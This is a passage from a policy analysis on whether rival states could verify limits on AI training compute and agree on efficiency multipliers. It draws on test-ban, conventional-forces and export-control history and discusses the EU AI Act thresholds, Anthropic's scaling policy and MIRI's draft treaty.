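Suppose an agreement allows a ratio of 2:1 and inspectors know each state's multiplier to within a factor of 3. They would ignore readings of up to 26:1, and so would miss more than half of all tenfold breaches, in which the true ratio is 20:1. To catch 95 percent of tenfold breaches, they would need to know each multiplier to within a factor of about 1.6. That is far more precise than studies of released models can be, but it is not implausible. To catch 95 percent of twofold breaches, they would need to know each multiplier to within about 16 percent, and no method for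 estimating a rival's multiplier comes near that.

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) describes a false alarm of this kind that American officials raised over Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated Soviet yields from the strength of seismic waves, using a curve based on its own tests in Nevada. But the rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves much more than the rock under the Soviet sites does. The Nevada curve therefore overestimated Soviet yields by a factor of three to four, judging by estimates from surface waves, which the difference in rock hardly affects.

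The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a seismic magnitude of about 6.2, which corresponds to about 630 kilotons on the Nevada curve. The correction the US government adopted in 1977 lowers this to about 355 kilotons, still more than twice the limit. The correction that Evernden and Marsh consider right for the main Soviet site lowers it to about 173 kilotons. They attribute the Reagan administration's charge of Soviet violations to the government's use of too small a correction. They do not regard the remaining excess as proof of cheating, because slight errors in the curve or in the rock's properties could explain it.

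Estimates of the efficiency multiplier are open to the same mistake. They depend on how steeply capability rises with compute, and Ho, Denain and colleagues took that slope (0.12 to 0.20) from Meta's Llama models alone. If a Chinese model scored 0.3 higher on their scale than an American one with the same training compute, its multiplier would be about 12 times the American model's with the lower slope and 4.5 times with the higher one. If neither slope fits Chinese methods, both figures are wrong. Seismologists could check the Nevada curve against surface waves and wave travel times, and the two methods agreed, but no comparable check exists for a laboratory that keeps its methods secret.

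According to van der Vink and Paine, the test-ban treaties also excused one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150-kiloton limit each year, because designers could not predict a weapon's exact yield. The provisions were commonly called the "whoops" clause. A similar allowance could cover a training run that ended slightly over a limit in FLOP. For a limit on effective compute, with each multiplier known to within a factor of 3, the allowance would have to excuse readings of up to 13 times the limit, so the limit would restrict very little.

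Repeated inspections might not correct an error in the multiplier. Random errors average out over several years, but an inspector who doesn't know about a rival's best method will make the same error every year until somebody reveals the method. If State B sees that the inspectors have put its multiplier at 3 when its own engineers measure 6, it can train with twice the effective compute the agreement allows and expect the next inspection to find nothing wrong.

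## Whether rival states could agree on a multiplier

Inspectors who cannot discover a rival's best training methods have to rely heavily on what the rival tells them. There is an argument that two governments could never agree on a multiplier this way. Each side keeps its best methods secret, and under a limit on effective compute, each gains by declaring a low multiplier for itself and a high one for its rival. Each therefore has reason to doubt the other's figure unless it comes with proof. But a government can prove its figure only by showing its methods, which the rival can then copy, removing the advantage that the multiplier measures.

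Some steps of this argument are much stronger than others.

### The incentive to misstate

The reasoning comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states fight when war is costly and some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. His two main answers are that states have private information about their strength and determination, which they have reason to misrepresent, and that they may be unable to commit credibly to keeping a bargain.

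*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both answers to AI. In its example, a country called Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour Weakville in a war. If each country would also lose the equivalent of a tenth of what they are fighting over, Strongland can expect 70 percent from a war and Weakville 10 percent, so both prefer any settlement that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 percent. But if Weakville believes the odds are even, it expects 40 percent from fighting and will concede no more than 60 percent, which is less than Strongland expects from a war. Strongland cannot correct that belief by announcing its true strength, because it would make the same announcement if the odds were even.

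A limit on effective compute gives a state a reason to understate its multiplier, even if it otherwise wants to look strong, because a lower multiplier allows it more training compute. Suppose an agreement allows each side 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and the true multipliers are 3 for State A and 6 for State B. If State B convinces the inspectors that the two multipliers are reversed, it can use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute instead of 1.7 × 10²⁵, while State A is limited to 1.7 × 10²⁵. State B then has four times State A's effective compute under an agreement meant to make them equal.

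This incentive exists only once there is a limit or a government expects one. Until then, companies have good reason to publicize their efficiency, which presumably attracts customers, investors and engineers. DeepSeek published the low cost of V3, and Xiaomi published its budget for reinforcement learning. Such claims are better evidence than anything those companies might declare after negotiations begin, and a government cannot withdraw a technical report that its rivals have already downloaded. But the evidence goes out of date quickly. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a measured multiplier will be too low by a factor of two within four months.

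The LessWrong essay describes the commitment problem as the greater danger as one state approaches superintelligence. The problem also affects agreement on a multiplier, because a government can honestly accept a figure today but can't promise that its engineers will find nothing better next month, and its rival can't be sure that the government would report what they found.

### Why inspecting algorithms is worse than inspecting chips

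Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, extend Fearon's puzzle from war to arming. Rivals could negotiate the outcome they reach by arming and save the money, yet they have very rarely done so. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring, which has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure the other side of its compliance, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security.

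Better monitoring technology does not necessarily make inspections easier to agree on. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) considers small satellites and AI as tools for inspectors, and argues that the information these tools collect can also give a rival a military advantage. If a new sensor improves espionage as much as it improves monitoring, a state may become less willing to accept inspections.

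The trade-off between verification and secrecy is unusually bad for algorithms. Counting missile silos may help an inspector's country target them, but it doesn't give that country the missiles. An inspector who reads a training method can bring it home, and his country's laboratories can start using it on their own chips.

The damage would also reach well beyond the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to restrict the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. A company can use the same method to train a coding assistant and a model for planning cyberattacks. Disclosing that method would expose the company's trade secrets even if neither government cared about the coding assistant.

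This problem is smaller for chips, because a state that learns how many chips its rival has does not gain any of them. Chips are also bulky, use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories, whereas a training method fits in a text file that anyone with access can copy without leaving a trace on the original.

Most researchers who work on verification also favor counting raw compute. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators measure raw training compute and not use effective compute for now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise proposes that inspectors count compute, and treats smaller amounts of it as a concern as algorithms improve.

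### How much is really secret

The assumption of secrecy fits American labs better than Chinese ones. DeepSeek publishes so much that American engineers can make a reasonable estimate of its multiplier, while Chinese engineers know much less about the methods of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Ideas also spread between companies that try to keep them secret. DeepSeek released R1 a few months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. American laboratories had reportedly been training with 8-bit arithmetic for some time before DeepSeek described its own version. An academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

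If secrets typically last seven months, an unpublished lead multiplies effective compute by about 1.9 when efficiency improves 3× a year, and by about 3.8 when it improves 10× a year. These figures are much less alarming than a wholly unknown multiplier, but the higher one would still turn a 2:1 disadvantage into an advantage of nearly 2:1. The seven-month estimate is also based on secrets that came out, and nobody outside a laboratory can say how long its best-kept secrets last.

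A state that wanted to reassure its rival could publish all its methods. Both sides could then use them, and the two multipliers would move closer together without any inspection. This would suit a follower much better than a leader, which would be giving up its lead. Chinese laboratories might also stop publishing under an agreement. Openness now wins them users and a reputation, but a limit on effective compute would give Beijing a reason to stop them, since every efficient method they described would count as evidence for a higher multiplier and therefore a smaller allowance of chips.

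### What a state can prove from results alone

A state can prove that its multiplier is at least a certain size without revealing its method. Suppose inspectors have verified how much compute State B used for a training run, and State B then lets them test the finished model. If the model performs as well as one trained by the reference method with six times the compute, State B's multiplier is at least 6.

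A good test result shows that a state has an efficient training method, but a poor result doesn't show that it lacks one. Its engineers may have trained the model badly on purpose, saved their best ideas for another run, or made a good model do badly on the test. Under a limit on effective compute, State B would want the inspectors to accept a low multiplier, which a test like this can't prove.

Commercial pressure makes it harder to hide a high multiplier. If a laboratory performs poorly for inspectors and then sells an excellent model, it reveals the deception, provided the inspectors know how much compute went into that model. To keep hiding its multiplier, the laboratory would have to give up the revenue from its best work, which would be expensive for American companies that depend on selling access to their models. A state laboratory with no customers could hide its multiplier easily,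 and so could a company that holds back its strongest models for other reasons.

### Reference runs, neutral inspectors and sealed checks

A reference run would make this kind of test routine. Engineers from both states would train models on a fixed number of chips in a facility that both sides monitored, while the facility's staff trained a model with the agreed reference method. Suppose State B's model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, matched a reference model trained with 4 × 10²³ FLOP. State B would then have shown a multiplier of at least 4. If its engineers brought their software in sealed form and took it away afterwards, State A would learn little beyond the score and the amount of compute, though memory use, power use and traffic between chips might give it some clues about the model's design.

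The organisers would have to decide whose data to use. In the grid of training runs published in September 2026, newer data saved more compute than newer training recipes. If both states had to train on the same text, a reference run would leave out any private data, which could account for much of the difference between them. If each brought its own sealed text, the inspectors could not check whether it contained the test answers.

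A small reference run can also fail to detect a method that helps only at larger scales. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, for example, saves almost no compute near 10¹⁹ FLOP but a great deal in much larger runs. A reference run of 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore barely distinguish a laboratory that had made the correction from one that had not.

Two governments could easily afford a series of runs at increasing scale, which would show whether the multiplier was rising or falling. At the speed and rental price that DeepSeek reported for V3, a run of 10²³ FLOP would take about 72,000 chip-hours and cost about $144,000. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million and take 20,000 chips 15 days. But a facility able to perform the larger runs could produce models not far behind the frontier, so the governments would have to agree on who could keep those models or how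 to destroy them. They would also have to extrapolate to runs larger than the ones they tested. If a method's advantage grew as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, a multiplier measured at 10²⁴ FLOP would be too low by a factor of 3.6 at 10²⁶.

State B's engineers could still bring last year's method. The facility would measure only what each state chose to show, and each would want to show as little as possible.

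A neutral technical body could read both sides' training code, question their engineers and examine records of past experiments, then publish only one figure for each state. Its staff would have a much better chance of noticing that a laboratory had left out its best work. But they would also know both countries' most valuable secrets, and one disloyal employee could pass on a method from memory, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would apply to them as it does to a rival's inspectors. The two governments would also struggle to find staff they both trusted, since the engineers best able to judge a frontier method have mostly worked for the laboratories under inspection.

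Inspectors could use cryptography to check a laboratory's claim without reading the underlying files. Before a training run, the laboratory could give them a hash of its software and data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Afterwards the laboratory could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the software matching the hash, run for a stated number of operations, produced the model that inspectors tested, and would disclose nothing else. Such proofs still take far more computation than the calculation they confirm, so nobody could yet produce one for a large training run. A substitute that takes less computation would be to repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on sealed hardware that both sides trust.

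Such a check could establish that a particular run had the multiplier the laboratory reported, but not that the laboratory had no better software elsewhere. To come closer to that, inspectors would need a record of every large training run in the country, with a hash for each. The best result among them would be an upper limit on the multiplier of the methods in use at scale, though not of methods that engineers had tried only in small experiments. Inspectors could trust the record only if they knew where all the state's chips were and how each had been used. A credible multiplier would therefore first require a credible chip count, which would have to be more intrusive than the count needed to enforce a simple limit on chips.

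### Counting soldiers and tanks

Rival alliances have failed to agree on figures much simpler than an efficiency multiplier. In 1973 twelve NATO countries and seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. According to the CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (1974), one of the West's aims was to make the two sides' forces less unequal.

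NATO wanted a common ceiling for both alliances, so every extra Pact soldier in the estimate was one more that the Pact would have to withdraw. In November 1973 the West estimated that the Pact had about 925,000 ground troops in the region, and a later NATO count still showed them outnumbering NATO's by more than 150,000. The Pact did not accept the Western count. Both sides presented new figures in 1980, but they never agreed on the number of Pact troops, and the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

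More was at stake than the number of soldiers. Christoph Bluth, who studied newly available archives on Pact policy, finds that the Eastern side was trying to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. Better data might have settled how large the Pact's armies were, but the Pact would still have wanted to keep them larger than NATO's.

In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact released its first comprehensive figures on the forces in Europe and said they showed "rough parity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. NATO had published its own count two months earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the two counts, which differed widely on tanks.

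| Whose count | NATO tanks | Warsaw Pact tanks | Pact tanks per NATO tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 16,424 | 51,500 | 3.1 |
| Warsaw Pact | 30,690 | 59,470 | 1.9 |

The Pact declared more tanks of its own than NATO had counted, but it also attributed almost twice as many to NATO as NATO reported for itself. Different rules for counting equipment in storage explain part of the disagreement. The Pact's method produced higher figures for both sides but made the imbalance look smaller, so an inspector who checked only for low declarations would have missed the effect on the ratio.

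American officials nevertheless called the Pact's figures "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, and thought they could lead to an early agreement. In November 1990 the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment.

Even then, the two sides disputed the data. The holdings that the Soviet Union declared at the signing differed from its earlier figures by 20,000 to 40,000 items, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks. Soviet diplomats explained that their army had moved a great deal of equipment during the negotiations. According to *Over my dead body!*, a history of the dispute, the two sides resolved this discrepancy after an analysis of two key documents supported the Soviet account. They had more difficulty agreeing on equipment that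 the Soviet Union regarded as exempt because it had been reassigned to coastal defence, naval infantry, civil defence and the rocket forces. In February 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, announced that the president would not submit the treaty to the Senate until that issue was resolved.

Under an agreement on effective compute, a state could use the same manoeuvre by reassigning chips from training to serving customers. Inspectors could visit the data centre, as they could visit a tank park, but they would have no comparable place to check whether a laboratory's multiplier was 3 or 6.

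### The same weapons at twice the cost

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence. Its analysts estimated the cost of the Soviet forces by counting what they contained and attaching a rouble price to each item. They raised the estimate because they now judged Soviet industry much less efficient at making weapons than they had assumed, so each tank or ship must have cost the Soviet economy more. They had not discovered twice as many weapons. The CIA's later *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put defence spending between 1967 and 1977 at 11 to 12 percent of gross national product, or 12 to 13 percent with a broader definition of defence.

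The revision was even larger for investment, meaning weapons and military construction. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a critical article about the revision, puts the new figures at about four times the old ones. In 1974 the agency's director had told a congressional subcommittee that investment had fallen from about 40 percent of Soviet defence spending in 1960 to about 20 percent in 1972. After the revision, the agency believed that the share had been about 40 percent since 1970. Its estimate of total spending had also doubled, which accounts for the fourfold increase.

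Like the CIA's estimate of the Soviet defense burden, effective compute multiplies something analysts can count by an efficiency they can't see. Inefficient factories made Soviet forces more expensive but no weaker, whereas an inefficient laboratory gets a weaker model from the same chips. But the CIA's error was large enough to upset a parity ratio. If a treaty had limited the Soviet Union to the burden the CIA estimated in 1975, the revised estimate would have been twice the limit, even though Soviet forces had not changed.

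The agency's critics already had some evidence that its figures were wrong, including covertly obtained data on the cost of shipbuilding and other defence items. Such evidence can improve a government's private estimate, but it is awkward to use in a negotiation because the government would have to reveal what it had stolen, and perhaps how, to persuade the other side.

Walsh, in *Expenditure Debate*, calls military spending one of the most intangible measures of relative strength in the debates of the 1970s. Nobody could say with confidence what a rouble was worth in dollars, and Soviet military work was spread over many ministries in a secretive state. American spending was far more open, but the total still depended on which criteria an analyst used. An American multiplier could be disputed in the same way. Laboratories in one country can differ by as much as a year of progress, so the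 two governments would have to choose between an average and the best laboratory before they could agree on a figure.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they have not agreed on a name for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both texts describe the talks' purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions training compute, efficiency or a balance between the two countries.

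Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the nearest the talks have come to measurement. A multiplier needs a performance test that both sides accept, so a common set of tests would be a useful first step. However, Bessent proposed the exchange for safety and said nothing about using it to compare the two countries' strength.

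Nine days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the meeting. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

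The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and China had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

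Neither government seems to want parity now. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". The United States would gain little from a fixed ratio if it expects to stay ahead, and China has reason to wait for better terms if it expects to catch up.

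VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, suggests that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Two governments could adopt a rule about such conduct without comparing their laboratories' efficiency.

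Even the incident channel needs definitions that do not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two sides to align their definitions of an AI accident. They have a better chance of agreeing on what counts as an accident than on a multiplier, because a state can often see the damage for itself when a foreign AI agent disrupts its hospitals or power grid.

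## Limits that work without an agreed multiplier

Two governments that cannot agree on a multiplier can still limit something they can count, such as the FLOP in a training run or the number of chips in a country. They know exactly what they have agreed to, but not how capable a permitted model will be in three years, because better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. Regulators and researchers have dealt with this in several ways, from revising the limit now and then to restricting the research that makes it outdated.

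### Thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The presumption brings extra duties but does not prohibit the model. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so an efficient developer does not automatically escape the rules. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives the figure as 10²⁵.

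The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

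The threshold now has consequences for developers, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The amendments of July 2026 gave companies more time to comply with other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not defer the duties for general-purpose models.

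Algorithmic progress led France and Germany to ask for a higher threshold because they wanted to single out the few most advanced models. A threshold with that purpose has to rise as developers spend more on training. Two rivals who feared a particular capability would instead want to catch every model that had it, so they would have to lower the threshold at regular intervals as methods improved.

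President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then used the same threshold in a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's threshold, this one triggers duties for developers but does not prohibit large training runs.

Proposals for international treaties generally set lower thresholds, often as outright limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposed thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, a gap equal to about eight years of progress at 3× a year. Miotti and Wasil proposed the lowest threshold, which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review.

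### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose two states ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and never revise the limit. The table shows the position after three years at three of the yearly rates from earlier estimates: 1.57× from the grid of small training runs, 3× from the statistical study of language models, and 10× from Ho's overall judgement.

| Yearly progress | Compute that the original methods would need to match the best permitted model | Cap that would still block what the original one blocked |
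|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10× | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |

The cap therefore admits models worth 4, 27 or 1,000 times as much compute as it did at the start. The two governments could leave it unchanged for several years at the slowest rate, but at the fastest it would hardly restrain anyone by the third year. A yearly review would limit the drift to one year's progress, though the governments would still have to choose a rate for lowering the cap. That is easier than agreeing on a multiplier for each state, because a single rate for the whole field does not rank one side above the other.

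Drift does not necessarily upset the balance between the two states, because progress that both share cancels out of the ratio. But a cap on individual training runs does not limit how many runs a state does. A state with ten times as many chips could train ten permitted models while its rival trained one, or serve ten times as many users. To keep a balance, the two states would also have to limit their total stocks of chips.

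### Computers measured in MTOPS

For decades, the United States required licences to export fast computers. Officials rated each computer by its Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Until 1998, national-security controls applied to computers above 260 MTOPS. The government then raised the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS and later raised it again. By October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) allowed companies to use a licence exception to ship computers of up to 28,000 or 45,000 MTOPS, depending on the destination.

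Officials had to keep raising the MTOPS limit because ordinary computers kept getting faster, and an outdated limit caught too many harmless machines. An outdated cap on AI training would instead let through too many capable models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the measure itself also went out of date. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform very quickly for video and sound. This overstated their ability to do scientific calculations by as much as a factor of two. The formula also rated clusters of ordinary processors as equal to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once. Those machines were expensive and mattered more for national security.

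In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace its earlier measure of computer performance with Adjusted Peak Performance. The new measure counts only operations on 64-bit numbers and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. The group set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

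These weights are efficiency multipliers for hardware, and 40 governments accepted them. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation because real machines varied widely. The approximation was good enough because anyone could see which kind of processor a computer had, and public benchmarks showed how the two kinds compared. A treaty on AI could in principle give similar weights to training methods, such as 2 for a mixture of experts, but an inspector can't see a training method from the outside. The Wassenaar states were also deciding what to withhold from others, so accepting a high weight didn't reduce a member's own computing power.

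American officials had considered more precise formulas that included the speed of a computer's memory or of the links between its processors. They rejected these partly because manufacturers would have had to disclose even more confidential data. They also considered simply counting processors, which raised problems of definition.

The limit still went out of date under the better measure. The group chose 0.75 partly because Chinese engineers had already built clusters of comparable capacity from ordinary parts. Two Visual Compliance publications report later increases: *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* says the group raised the limit again after its 2009 meeting, and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* says it did so once more after its 2015 meeting.

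The United States introduced export criteria for AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with slower links to other chips, which DeepSeek used for V3. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the criteria in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Any limit on one feature of a chip gives manufacturers a reason to keep that feature just below the limit and improve the others.

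### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic has used effective compute as a threshold, but only to decide when to test its own models. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models if it could not keep up with its safety procedures. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more training compute, so a FLOP count alone would not have been enough to measure it.

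That version called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic would estimate by tracking its models' performance, such as their loss on a test set. A company can make this estimate for itself fairly easily because it knows its own methods, has run the smaller experiments needed to draw the curve, and gains little from deceiving itself.

In October 2024 Anthropic divided its assessments into preliminary and comprehensive ones. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company would carry out a new comprehensive assessment if a check showed that six months had passed or effective compute had risen more than fourfold since the last one. The post's author complained that the company had promised only to check "routinely". A reply, apparently from someone at the company, read the policy as a commitment to a comprehensive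 assessment at least every six months.

The six-month clock makes errors in the multiplier much less serious. If effective compute grows 15× a year, it quadruples in about six months, so the fourfold trigger and the clock would start the tests at almost the same time. If the company underestimated its progress by a factor of two, it would not notice the fourfold increase until effective compute had really risen eightfold, after about nine months. The clock would have started the tests three months earlier.

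Anthropic's release decisions also did not depend on the multiplier, because the May 2025 version let the company deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the relevant threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. An error in effective compute could therefore delay a test but not, by itself, put the company in breach. Under a treaty that limits effective compute, the same error could make a permitted training run count as a violation.

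Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies on published Risk Reports. Anthropic says it will redact some details, such as information about its training methods, that outsiders would need to check an efficiency multiplier. The company also aims to have independent reviewers examine the reports. That could help, but a rival government would have to trust the reviewers.

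One of the policy's newer thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research, which version 3 described in terms of doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found it unclear. This kind of threshold is even harder to check from outside than a fourfold increase, because it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without the AI's help.

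### A cap backed by limits on research

The most detailed proposal for two rival states is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025. The team wants to halt progress towards superintelligence rather than balance the two states' strength, but the treaty's limits could serve either purpose.

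| Activity | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Any other training run | Needs approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP |
| Cluster of chips outside monitored facilities | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s |

All of DeepSeek's models from V3 to V4 would have exceeded the first limit. The second limit is there because many powerful models already exist, and no government can withdraw the ones that developers have published. This limit may be too high to prevent large improvements. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, teaching a model to use tools took about 0.1 percent of its original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 10²² FLOP, the level where monitoring starts.

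The chip limit makes the other limits harder to break in secret. The team estimates that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so they would need around two years to reach 10²⁴. To close the loophole of 8-bit arithmetic, the draft rates chips by operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,824 in the draft's units. A chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score in either format.

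The caps do not fall automatically. The head of the treaty's technical body could change them at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. If they disagreed, the old caps would return and become less restrictive as methods improved. A state with a private lead in efficiency might well prefer that outcome.

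The two governments could avoid this deadlock by writing a schedule into the treaty that lowers the cap every year unless both agree to stop it. They might still choose the wrong rate. If the cap fell 3× a year while efficiency improved 10× a year, the effective compute allowed would grow 37-fold in three years, which is far less than the 1,000-fold growth under a fixed cap. If efficiency improved only 1.57× a year, the same schedule would reduce the effective compute allowed to about a seventh of its original level in that time.

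No schedule for lowering the limit could continue for long, because smaller and smaller clusters would come to matter. At 3× a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one chip within three years. The team warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubts that anyone could or should monitor them. It also points out that progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

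The team therefore proposes that the treaty also ban or monitor research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, make AI chips more efficient, or allow models to be trained outside monitored facilities. Applications such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on a shared list, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site.

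The common list would remove the need for a multiplier. If both states may use only the same methods in large runs, comparing their raw compute is enough. Inspectors would check the code for unlisted methods instead of measuring each state's efficiency. But they would have to read the code and have access to the training data, which would bring back the problem of secrecy even though the draft forbids them to take storage devices away.

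The team concedes that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". A government might also be unable to enforce the ban, critics object, because a handful of people with ordinary computers can work on a new idea. The team expects intelligence agencies to notice large projects but accepts that they might miss small ones. It replies that leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Under the treaty, both countries would interview such people, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. But attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000, so probably many more people could contribute than now work at the frontier.

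Another objection is that a government could abuse its powers to track researchers and monitor training, violating civil liberties. The team replies that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because very few people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Restrictions on knowledge have precedents, including the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The team acknowledges that American courts have never settled whether the government can constitutionally apply this rule to private individuals.

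### Whether a cap on chips would slow research

A cap on hardware might make a research ban unnecessary if researchers needed a lot of compute to find better methods. To test this, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

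| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of most current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps a network's internal values in range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory for training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |
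| FlashAttention (2022) | Moves data through a chip more efficiently | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

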